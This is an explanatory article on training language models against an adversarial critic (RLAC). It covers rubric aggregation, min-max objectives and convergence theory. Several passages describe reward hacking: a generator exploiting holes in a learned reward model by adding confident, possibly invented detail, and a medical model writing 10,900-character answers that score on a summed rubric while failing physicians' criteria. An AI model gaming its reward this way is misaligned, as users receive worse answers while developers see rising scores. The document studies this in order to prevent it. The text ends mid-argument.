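# Training a language model against an adversarial critic: rubrics, min-max objectives and worst-case rewards

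## Why free-form answers are hard to reward

Training against an adversarial critic is a way to fine-tune a language model that writes open-ended text, such as a biography or a computer program. A second language model, the critic, reads each answer and identifies one requirement that the answer probably fails. An outside tool checks that requirement, and both models are trained on the result. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for "reinforcement learning with adversarial critic", proposed the approach in this form. A first version of the paper appeared in November 2025. The approach addresses a practical problem with reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every answer. Nobody has an easy, trustworthy way to score most of what people ask language models to write.

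### Learning from a reward

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large amount of it. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after that, and a large part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe the procedure as a loop. The model receives a prompt and samples some answers. Each answer is given a number, the reward, which can come from a person, a program or another model. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely, and the loop repeats with the adjusted model. Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting far from the reference model, a frozen copy of its starting point. This penalty helps keep the model's language fluent and limits the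 damage a flawed reward can do.

Mathematics suits this loop well. One problem that Clay and colleagues use, from the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. A short program extracts the model's final answer, compares it with the correct answer, 117, and returns 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. This check takes almost no compute and gives the same score every time, two of the advantages that *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, lists for rewards that a program computes. The check is basically sound, but it can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected format. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), modern systems often add symbolic simplification to the exact match, so that 0.5 and 1/2 can count as the same number.

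### Programs and biographies

A computer can check a program by running it against tests. A failed test proves that the program has a bug, but passing the tests is only weak evidence that it is correct. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, write programs for three coding benchmarks. They then measured how many of the programs that passed the public tests, the ones a training run would typically have available, were still wrong. The share was 20.7% on CodeContests, 24.0% on LiveCodeBench and 64.5% on TACO. A training run that gives a reward of 1 for passing would therefore reinforce many broken programs, including any that work only on the tested inputs. Adding tests helps, but a nontrivial program can receive an unlimited number of inputs, so somebody has to choose which ones to try.

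A biography has no reference answer. Two good biographies of the same person may share hardly a sentence, and one biography may be accurate in most places and wrong in one. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes open-ended tasks in general as ones where many different answers can be valid and a given answer may satisfy only some parts of the request. Each factual claim in a biography can still be checked on its own, but the number of claims makes this difficult. Wu and colleagues count about 17 separate claims in a four-sentence biography and about 30 in an eight-sentence one, and reinforcement learning needs a reward for every answer the model samples.

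Even when every requirement has been checked, there is no general rule for combining the results. Wu and colleagues ask, for example, whether a program's correct handling of even numbers should outweigh its handling of primes. They count an answer as correct only if it meets every requirement.

The generator is the language model that developers are fine-tuning to produce answers; many papers call it the policy. A criterion is one checkable requirement on an answer, such as "the birth year is right" or "the code handles an empty input". A rubric is the set of criteria for one prompt, sometimes with a weight on each. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines it the same way, but Wu and colleagues use "rubric" in the RLAC paper to mean a single criterion, so when they write that the critic proposes a rubric, they mean one requirement.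 The critic is the model that reads an answer and proposes a criterion the answer probably fails. The validator is the tool or model that determines whether the answer meets a given criterion, for example by looking up a claim or running a test.

Ordinary rubrics are already a common way to extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code. A language model acting as judge marks the answer on each criterion, and a formula combines the marks into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that the drawback is a strong dependence on the quality of the judge.

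### Three rewards for one biography

Wu and colleagues illustrate the options with a biography of Michael Jackson, but a shorter text from the same paper works just as well. It is a sample paragraph about Albert Einstein, included in the critic's instructions. According to the first sentence, Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics for discovering the photoelectric effect. According to the second, he was born in New York City and later moved to Europe to continue his studies. The third credits him with the theory of relativity, and the fourth mentions his equation relating mass and energy. Einstein was in fact born in Ulm, Germany.

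One option is to check everything, which researchers call enumerative verification. A language model splits the paragraph into single claims, perhaps nine of them here, and the validator looks up each one. If it rejects the birthplace and the later move to Europe and accepts the rest, the paragraph scores seven out of nine, about 0.78. This is the most thorough option, but it also takes the most work because every claim needs its own check. The score also counts some mistakes more than once, as it does here, where the two rejected claims reflect the same mistake. Wu and colleagues give a worse case, a single sentence about the Hong Kong singer and actor Aaron Kwok that splits into seven claims. Six of them are overlapping statements that he is a singer, an actor, or both, so the score counts that one fact several times, whether the validator accepts or rejects it.

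Developers can avoid the lookups by training a reward model on people's judgements of answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) reviews the common recipe, in which people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Other reward models learn from absolute ratings. The trained model can quickly give the Einstein paragraph a single score without a list of its claims, but nothing in the procedure establishes where Einstein was born. A fluent paragraph with the wrong city might well score as high as one with the right city.

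The larger worry is that a generator trained against such a score for a long time may learn reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without raising the quality it stands for. *What Broke & Why* describes a learned reward model as an approximation with holes that the model under training can find. These holes probably matter more as training goes on, because the generator starts to produce answers unlike any that people compared. If the reward model scores confident detail highly, the generator can raise its score by adding such detail, true or invented. Hand-written rewards have the same problem on a smaller scale. In one exercise, Clay and colleagues rewarded a model whenever its output contained a particular film quotation, and added a length penalty to stop it from collecting the reward by rambling.

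The RLAC option sends one claim to the validator. For the Einstein paragraph, Wu and colleagues show the critic an example output with three short lines: a reason (he was born in Ulm), a sentence number (2), and the doubtful claim that Einstein was born in New York City. The validator confirms that the claim appears in that sentence and checks it against Wikipedia. The claim is false, so the critic receives a reward of 1 and the generator receives 0. If the claim had been true, the rewards would have been reversed. This method needs one lookup instead of nine, and the verdict still depends on an outside source.

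The generator's reward of 1 means only that the one claim the critic picked held up. If the critic had picked the sentence on relativity, a paragraph with the wrong birthplace would have received full reward. The reward is therefore only as good as the critic's choice of claim, which is the main reason to train the critic too. Wu and colleagues show the effect of this training with an eight-sentence biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud. Before training, the critic disputed the opening statement that she is a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it picked the sixth sentence, which says she led Friday prayer in a major American mosque, and objected that the prayer took place in a church hall in New York. A better critic could also find a subtler error in the Einstein paragraph, since Einstein won his prize for explaining the photoelectric effect, which Heinrich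 Hertz had discovered in 1887.

### From a reward to a change in the model

A reward affects a model only when an algorithm uses it to update the weights. Two algorithms are very common in this literature, and Wu and colleagues state that their method works with either, though they use the first.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. Pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly have more influence on the update. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to learn from human preference data without the usual separate reward model and reinforcement learning loop. In RLAC, the pairs come from the validator instead, and an answer that passed the validator's check is preferred over an answer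 to the same prompt that failed. The critic trains in the same way on pairs of criteria, where the preferred criterion exposed a real failure and the rejected one did not. If every sampled answer to a prompt passes, or every one fails, there is no pair and the generator learns nothing from that prompt.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. The paper used 64 sampled answers per question. Each answer receives a reward, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. With four answers and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer gets about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. PPO, the older standard algorithm, needed a second large model to estimate the expected reward.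 Textbooks also call that model a "critic", but it is unrelated to the critic in RLAC because it predicts a score and doesn't propose criteria. Like DPO, GRPO depends on contrast, because when every answer in a group earns the same reward, none is above average. This matters most when success is rare. In the film quotation exercise, which rewarded only the complete quotation, a model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned it after 40 steps without improvement, and a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it.

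### Where the idea comes from

Training a model against an adversary is older than language models of this kind. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained one network to produce synthetic data, such as images, and a second, the discriminator, to estimate whether a sample was real or came from the first network. They compared the two to counterfeiters and police, who push each other to improve. They also warned that a generator trained too long against an outdated discriminator can collapse into producing the same few outputs. RLAC keeps this alternation but adds a validator. The discriminator's own estimate is the training signal in the 2014 design, whereas a critic in RLAC gains nothing from objecting to an answer unless the validator confirms the failure.

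Tiny changes to a picture can fool an image classifier. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers against an adversary that looks for such changes. Their training has two nested parts. The inner part searches for the most damaging change to an image within a fixed limit, and the outer part adjusts the classifier to withstand it. This approach is appealing because if the classifier's error stays small under the worst permitted change, it is guaranteed to stay small under all of them. Wu and colleagues cite this work for their own objective, in which the worst criterion replaces the worst change to the image. The search is harder with text. Mądry and colleagues could use the classifier's gradients to find a damaging change, but this doesn't work for a criterion written in words, so in RLAC a language model has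 to learn to find the worst criterion.

Red-teaming self-play also sets an adversary against a language model, as in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). That adversary writes prompts meant to provoke a bad answer, while the critic in RLAC writes a criterion for an answer that already exists.

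## Writing the objective as a two-player game

Wu and colleagues use four equations to turn their strict rule, that a correct answer meets every criterion, into a game between the generator and the critic. Most of the difficulty is in the last step, which replaces a search over all criteria with a trained model and so holds only if that model is good enough.

### From every criterion to the worst one

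Let $s$ be a prompt drawn from a collection of training prompts $\mathcal{S}$, and let $a$ be an answer to it. The generator is a probability distribution $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that the model writes answer $a$ when it receives prompt $s$. The set $\mathcal{C}(s)$ contains the criteria for that prompt, and $c$ is one of them. $R(s,a,c)$ is the result of a check: 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over random draws. The goal is then

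$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[\prod_{c\in\mathcal{C}(s)} R(s,a,c)\Big] \tag{1}$$

The product of the check results is 1 if the answer meets every criterion and 0 if it fails any. Its average over answers is the probability that the generator writes a fully correct one. The outer average is over prompts, and "arg max" denotes the generator that makes this average highest.

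The set $\mathcal{C}(s)$ depends only on the prompt, but a false claim about Einstein's birthplace appears in some biographies and not in others. A natural reading of the notation makes each criterion conditional, as in "anything the text states about the birthplace is right", so a text that never mentions the birthplace passes. An empty page would then meet every factual criterion, so the setup needs a separate requirement for content. Wu and colleagues instruct the generator to write a fixed number of sentences, four or eight, which rules out the empty page but still allows vague sentences.

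Because every check returns 0 or 1, the product is the same as the minimum:

$$\mathbf{1}\{R(s,a,c)=1 \text{ for all } c\in\mathcal{C}(s)\} \;=\; \min_{c\in\mathcal{C}(s)} R(s,a,c) \tag{2}$$

The left side equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. With results of 1, 1, 0 and 1, both sides are 0. The product and the minimum only coincide for pass-or-fail checks. Two graded scores of 0.9 have a product of 0.81 and a minimum of 0.9, so a developer who uses graded scores has to choose between them. Putting the minimum into equation 1 gives

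$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[\min_{c\in\mathcal{C}(s)} R(s,a,c)\Big] \tag{3}$$

The new form does not yet reduce the computation, because finding the minimum still means searching all the criteria, and a program may have infinitely many possible tests. But it shows that one failed criterion is enough to determine the reward for a faulty answer.

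### Replacing the search with a critic

The critic is a second probability distribution, $\pi_c(c \mid s,a)$, which proposes a criterion after reading both the prompt and the answer. Wu and colleagues replace the minimum over criteria with a minimum over critics:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi_c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_c(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,c)\big] \tag{4}$$

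The paper states that equations 1 and 4 have the same solution, and cites Mądry and colleagues instead of giving a proof. The proof is short. For any prompt and answer, a critic's expected result is an average of check results, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. A critic that always names a failing criterion when one exists reaches that minimum. The best critic therefore reproduces the minimum in equation 3 for every answer, and the generator's objective is unchanged. This holds even for an infinite set of criteria, because every check result is zero or one, so there is always a smallest result.

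The equivalence holds only if the critic can find a failing criterion in every faulty answer the generator writes. The validator must also be accurate, because the critic earns the same reward whether it finds a real failure or the validator wrongly rejects a true claim.

The demand on the critic may be unrealistic. Mądry and colleagues faced the same problem with images, and wrote that it was not clear whether anyone could solve it in reasonable time. They tested this by starting the search for a damaging change from 100,000 random points for each of five images. For each image, the searches ended at very similar levels of damage, with no outliers, which was decent evidence that a gradient-based attacker would not find anything much worse. For a critic that writes criteria in words, the comparable test is to check everything and count the errors the critic missed.

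One related experiment allows such a count because its benchmark includes the correct answers. In *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation*, Yu, Imani and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to fill in lines of a US tax form and a verifier to object to wrong entries or stay silent. After training with Qwen3-8B, wrong entries that the verifier let pass made up 30% of all test lines, or roughly 70% of the wrong entries. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the figures were 40% and about 85%. These miss rates don't carry over directly to RLAC, because this verifier is also rewarded for staying silent about a correct entry, but they are far from what the proof assumes.

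### Why the critic has to see the answer

In equation 3 the minimum sits inside the average over answers, so each answer meets its own worst criterion. A critic that saw only the prompt could not do this. It would have to settle on a criterion, or a random mixture of criteria, before knowing which answer it would face. The minimum would then move outside the average, and this can only raise the generator's score:

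$$\min_{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[R(s,a,c)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\min_{c} R(s,a,c)\big]$$

Suppose the generator can write two answers to a prompt. Answer A fails only criterion 1, and answer B fails only criterion 2.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 1 |
| Answer B | 1 | 0 |

A generator that writes A and B equally often scores 0.5 against a critic that sees only the prompt, because half the answers pass whether the critic names criterion 1, criterion 2 or any mixture of the two. A critic that sees the answer names the criterion it fails, which is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the score is 0. Equation 1 also gives 0, since neither answer is fully correct.

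The problem grows with the number of different mistakes. If a generator spreads its output evenly over ten faulty answers, each failing a different criterion, only a tenth of its outputs fail any one criterion, and it scores 0.9 against a prompt-only critic. A generator that writes a fully correct answer 80% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake scores only 0.8, because the critic can choose the criterion which that mistake fails. Training would therefore favor the first generator, even though all its answers are faulty.

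A generator that is always fully correct scores 1 against both kinds of critic, so the two objectives differ only for imperfect generators, which are what developers have during training. The same problem arises when a system writes its rubric before seeing the answer and then checks only one criterion from it. Checking the whole rubric avoids the problem but requires enumerative verification, in which every criterion is checked.

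### Who commits first

In Equation 4, the generator fixes its policy first, and the critic then picks the best reply. Real training has no such order because the two models take turns. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 settles whether the order matters for games in which two players have opposed payoffs and finitely many choices.

The table of answers A and B shows how the theorem works when the critic sees only the prompt. If the generator has to commit to a single answer first, the critic names the criterion that answer fails, and the score is 0. If the critic has to commit to a single criterion first, the generator writes the answer that passes, and the score is 1. If both sides can randomise, the generator can secure an average score of 0.5 by writing A and B equally often, and the critic can hold it to 0.5 by naming the two criteria equally often. Neither side then gains by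 waiting to see the other's probabilities. This score of 0.5 is the value of the game, and von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has one.

When the critic sees the answer, it chooses a plan that assigns a criterion to each possible answer. Two answers and two criteria allow four plans, and the plan "1 for A, 2 for B" gives 0 against any generator, so the value is 0 whichever side commits first. The theorem concerns only which side fixes its policy first. In every round, the critic still reads the answer before choosing a criterion.

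A finite vocabulary allows only finitely many texts of limited length, so in principle the theorem covers language models. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a generalisation of the theorem for a different game, in which a generator plants mistakes in the steps of a mathematical solution and a reward model tries to detect them. The paper shows that this game has an equilibrium, meaning a pair of policies from which neither side gains by changing alone. It also notes in a footnote that an equilibrium among policies may not correspond to any setting of a network's weights, and that gradient training may not find it.

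RLAC's game is simpler than most in that a perfect critic's best strategy doesn't depend on the generator. Such a critic would identify a real error in every faulty text, whoever wrote it. Actual critics have limited ability and do better if they specialise in the mistakes that the generator currently makes, which is the reason to keep retraining them.

### Thirty claims, two of them false

An invented example illustrates the effect of a better critic. An eight-sentence biography contains 30 factual claims, two of which are false, and the validator makes no mistakes. The figures below come from arithmetic, not a training run.

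| How the reward is set | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Average over all 30 claims | 0.933 |
| One claim picked at random | 0.933 |
| Four different claims picked at random, all of which must pass | 0.747 |
| One claim from a critic that finds an error 60% of the time | 0.4 |
| One claim from a perfect critic | 0 |

The average is 28/30. One check chosen at random passes with probability 28/30, so the expected reward is the same, but each reward is either 1 or 0 and therefore much noisier. Four different checks chosen at random all pass with probability 28/30 × 27/29 × 26/28 × 25/27, or 0.747. This example uses four because Wu and colleagues had the critic propose four criteria for each biography, and their appendix treats an answer as good when it passes all the checks.

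A text with no false claims would earn 1 in every row, so the gap between 1 and each reward in the table shows how strongly that method separates a clean text from this one. Averaging separates them by 0.067. A random check exposes the faulty text only once in 15 attempts. The 60% critic separates the two by 0.6 with one lookup, and random checking would need eleven lookups to do as well. Training the critic therefore moves the expected reward from the average over criteria towards the worst case, and most real critics produce a reward somewhere between the two. This does not establish that the worst case is the right objective.

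Several proposals from the same critic lower the reward further. If four proposals each had an independent 60% chance of exposing an error, the text would pass all of them only 2.6% of the time. But a critic that reads the same text four times will probably repeat some objections, so the actual pass rate would lie between 2.6% and 40%.

### What a partly trained critic guarantees

An imperfect critic can still support a guarantee, though a weaker one than equation 4 suggests. Suppose the critic exposes every kind of faulty answer with probability at least $q$, and let $r$ be the generator's average reward. With a correct validator, only faulty answers ever lose reward, and each loses it at least a fraction $q$ of the time. It follows that

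$$\text{share of faulty answers} \;\le\; \frac{1-r}{q}$$

With an average reward of 0.9 and $q = 0.6$, at most one answer in six is faulty. With $q = 0.1$ the bound is 1, so a generator that never writes a correct answer could still average 0.9.

The weakness is that $q$ has to hold for the kind of mistake the critic catches least often, whereas developers usually measure its average success. Suppose a critic catches wrong dates 90% of the time and wrong places 10% of the time. A generator that writes texts with one wrong date and texts with one wrong place equally often gets an average reward of 0.5. Texts with wrong places get more reward, so training shifts the generator towards them, and its average reward can rise to 0.9 while every text still contains an error. The critic's measured success then falls from 50% to 10%, although its weights have not changed. A critic that trains alongside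 the generator may learn to catch wrong places once they become common, but no theorem bounds how long this will take.

A weak critic may also do some damage early in training. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies, factual precision (the share of claims that Wikipedia supports) fell from 0.653 to 0.641 before rising. They attribute the dip to a critic that had not yet learned to find the obvious errors and often raised minor or mistaken objections. That explanation is plausible, though the drop is small and could be partly noise.

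### Whether alternating updates converge

Training has to reach the game's solution by adjusting the weights of two networks in turn, and this can fail even in very simple games. Suppose one player controls a number $x$ and wants $xy$ to be small, while the other controls $y$ and wants it to be large. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both players take small gradient steps at the same moment, they spiral outwards. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by about 64% in 100 steps. If they alternate, as the models in RLAC do, they circle the solution without ever converging to it. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (2026) lists cycling and divergence among the known failures of such methods.

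In ordinary training, each small step can lower a single loss, which records the progress. In a game, one player's progress is the other's setback, so no single quantity has to fall, and this makes the general problem harder. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that finding even a local solution is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method, and it includes the search for Nash equilibria. Earlier proofs needed rules that tied one player's permitted choices to the other's. The new proof doesn't need them, so it comes closer to the case of two separately trained networks.

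The February result depends on PPAD problems being hard. In May, *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) removed that assumption for any method that uses only evaluations of the objective and its gradients. In the worst case, the number of evaluations such a method needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters or with the required accuracy. For plain minimisation, the number needed to find a comparable point within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the tolerance quadruples it.

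These worst-case theorems rule out a method that works for every smooth game, but they leave open whether the games that arise between language models are among the hard ones. Theorists have therefore looked for extra structure that makes a game tractable. In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) proved that alternating gradient updates reach an equilibrium, with high probability, in some games between two-layer neural networks. They describe it as the first such result for these networks. The proof requires a game that is well behaved in terms of the networks' outputs, a suitable random starting point, and very wide networks, whose required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples. The theorem does not cover a pretrained language model, which has many layers and does not start from random weights.

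Another approach changes the game by giving both players the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. *RSPO* (2025) trains a language model against itself, with a proof that the policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. Juneja and colleagues also use such penalties and claim fast convergence. They argue that the two players converge if the penalty is strong enough to make each player's own problem well-behaved. This works in a game like equation 4, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss and the interaction between them cancels. Their own game lacks this property, so the penalty must also outweigh the interaction. Both guarantees apply to policies treated as tables of probabilities, not to the weights of a network.

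The penalty also changes the game's solution. In the 30-claim example, suppose the reference critic picks claims at random, and the trained critic minimises the generator's reward plus $\tau$ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from that reference. This divergence is a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. With $\tau = 0.5$, the best possible critic finds an error only 35% of the time, so the faulty text still earns 0.65 on average. With $\tau = 0.2$, it finds one 91% of the time. A strong penalty makes the game easier to solve but pulls its solution back towards the average. RLAC resets the reference to the latest model after each round, so its penalty slows the critic's changes without tying it to its starting point.

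Many guarantees also don't apply to the final policy, which is the one a developer would normally ship. According to *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), classical results about self-play mostly concern the average of all the policies seen during training. In the game with $x$ and $y$, the average of the alternating steps approaches 0 even though the players never stop circling. To use an average policy, a developer would have to keep every checkpoint and pick one at random for each prompt, but developers normally keep only the last one. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves an average-type guarantee for one family of language-model methods and lists this mismatch as a limitation. Guarantees for the final policy, called last-iterate guarantees, do exist for some two-player games, and *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in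 Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) tightened one of them. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) reports no general guarantee that self-play reaches an equilibrium in its alignment games with more than two players, which is a reason for caution about training the validator as well.

The tax-form study by Yu and colleagues has the theorem closest to RLAC's setting, because it covers alternating GRPO updates to a generator and a verifier. Under standard technical assumptions, the updates follow a smooth path along which each model follows the gradient that increases its own reward. If the path settles at an isolated stable point, neither model can improve there by taking a small step along its gradient. That point is a local equilibrium only under the further assumption that each model's policy is the best one nearby. The theorem does not show that a given run will settle.

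## Rewarding the worst case or the average

RLAC rewards an answer according to its worst criterion, whereas most systems that train on rubrics use an average, which lets a strong point make up for a weak one. There is good evidence that adding up separately scored criteria can fail badly, but much weaker evidence that a strict minimum is the right replacement.

### Four formulas

Suppose a judge gives an answer the scores $v_1, \dots, v_n$ on $n$ criteria, each between 0 and 1, and criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$. A hard gate sets a pass mark $t$ for a compulsory set $E$ of criteria and averages the rest. The table shows four rules applied to two answers, with thirty equally weighted criteria. The even answer scores 0.9 on all thirty, and the uneven answer scores 1 on twenty-nine and 0.1 on the last. The gate has five compulsory criteria and a pass mark of 0.5.

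| Rule | Formula | Even answer | Uneven answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | $\sum_i w_i v_i \,/\, \sum_i w_i$ | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Product | $\prod_i v_i$ | 0.042 | 0.1 |
| Minimum | $\min_i v_i$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hard gate | $\mathbf{1}\{v_i \ge t \text{ for all } i \in E\} \cdot \sum_{i \notin E} w_i v_i \,/\, \sum_{i \notin E} w_i$ | 0.9 | 0 if the low score is compulsory, otherwise 0.96 |

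The product and the minimum agree for pass-or-fail checks, but here they rank the two answers in opposite orders. The product of thirty scores of 0.9 is only 0.042, so the consistently good answer gets a lower reward than the one with a serious failure. The product also shrinks as a developer adds criteria. The geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product, removes this shrinkage but keeps the same order, with 0.9 for the consistently good answer and 0.93 for the other.

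*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) is a standard reference for the weighted average, which it calls explicit aggregation. The alternative it describes is implicit aggregation, in which a judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights for undesirable properties, then averages again over several rubrics for the same prompt.

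Smooth versions of "everything must hold" also exist. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to modify molecules towards several target properties, compares the geometric mean with a soft minimum, $-\tfrac{1}{k}\log\sum_i e^{-k v_i}$. With a large $k$, improving the soft minimum depends almost entirely on improving the worst property, while the geometric mean gives every property some influence and low ones more.

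When scores are graded, equal weights don't give criteria equal influence. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored each criterion by the log-probability that a judge model answers "yes" minus the log-probability that it answers "no". They measured each criterion's gain, which is the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of answers that fail it. With Mistral-7B as the judge on one dataset, the average gain was about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria. A criterion with a gain of 30 moves an equally weighted average twice as much as one with a gain of 15.

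Equalising the gains made the rankings worse, even when Fan and colleagues used the true labels to do it. The share of answer groups in perfect order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies that criterion's noise. Limiting how far any one criterion can separate two answers worked better. A minimum over such scores would probably be more fragile than an average, since a criterion on which the judge always gives low scores would decide the reward whether or not the answer was at fault. RLAC avoids this by using pass-or-fail checks.

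### When one failure should decide

The main argument for rewarding the worst case is that one fatal error can spoil a whole answer. A program that crashes on an empty input is broken, and a medical answer that misses an emergency is dangerous, even if everything else in them is right.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this in medicine by training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of rubric criteria. Coverage, the model's score on a medical benchmark's detailed criteria for each case, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that training never used, called appropriateness, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

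This seems to happen because a summed reward gives an easy criterion as much credit as a hard one of equal weight. A reminder to drink water can add as much to the reward as a correct decision about urgency, and the model can produce the reminder far more reliably. The incentive was already visible in edits to the untrained model's answers, where naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

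The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups $I_1, \dots, I_K$, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where to send the patient. A group counts only if all its criteria hold:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} v_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 or 0, and for something the answer should avoid, 1 means the answer avoided it. ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group, such as one that voids the group if the answer delays urgent care. The formula is a compromise that takes a product within each group and an average across groups.

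| Reward for the medical model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with everything in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Judge's single score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

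Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. The gain from grouping is good evidence against adding up separately scored criteria, but not for strict all-or-nothing scoring, because partial credit and a single overall score did about as well. None of the reward-trained models in the table came close to the untrained one on appropriateness. A model fine-tuned on example answers, without reinforcement learning, scored 66.3.

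The premise also fits some tasks better than others. The same weighted-sum training lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing, and the paper does not explain the writing result. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared ways to combine a model's scores for the steps of a solution and found the mean slightly better than the minimum, even though mathematical proof should be the ideal case for a minimum, since one wrong step invalidates everything after it. The paper kept the minimum anyway, on the principle that a proof is only as strong as its weakest step. A likely reason the mean did better is that step scores are noisy, and a minimum tends to select the step that the model has most underrated.

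### Weights and trade-offs

Wu and colleagues also argue that nobody knows the right weights, and a minimum needs none. The medical results give this some support, since reweighting the rubric left appropriateness at 25.3. But with a minimum, the developer's choice of which criteria to include matters more, because a low score on any one of them is enough to make the reward low. In RLAC, the criteria are effectively whatever the critic can propose and the validator will accept, so the instructions to both models largely determine which criteria matter, as weights do in an average.

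A third argument is that a worst-case reward stops the generator from trading hard criteria for easy ones. This is correct for criteria on the list, as the grouped formula shows. If the criteria in a group hold independently, improving one raises the expected reward in proportion to the probability that all the others hold. In a group of three where the other two each hold 90% of the time, meeting the third adds 81% of the group's weight to the expected reward. If they each hold only 20% of the time, it adds 4%. The generator therefore gains little by meeting only the easy criteria, but it also gains little from real progress while it is still far from a complete answer.

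The generator can also leave things out. Suppose each claim it writes is correct with probability 0.95, independently of the others. A text with thirty claims is then free of errors 21% of the time and a text with ten claims 60% of the time, while the average score is 0.95 for both. A reward given only to error-free texts therefore favours saying less unless something else requires content. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes the opposite problem with summed scores, which reward material nobody requested.

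### One error or ten

A perfect critic gives the same reward, 0, to a biography with one false claim and to a biography with ten. DPO and GRPO learn by comparing answers to the same prompt, so the generator gets no credit for removing nine of the ten errors. Wu and colleagues sample ten biographies per prompt, so if 1% of a generator's biographies are free of errors, fewer than 10% of the batches contain an error-free one to learn from.

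The medical experiment had this problem when it merged all the criteria into one group. About two thirds of the batches contained only identical rewards, which probably explains the lower coverage. For this reason, *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues, contrary to RLAC, that a GRPO reward should vary whenever answers differ in quality, and so should not reduce partial credit to pass or fail.

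RLAC replies that real critics miss errors. Suppose a critic overlooks each error independently with probability p and objects to one of the errors it notices. If it notices none, it picks a true claim and the generator gets a reward of 1. The expected reward for an output with n errors is then p^n.

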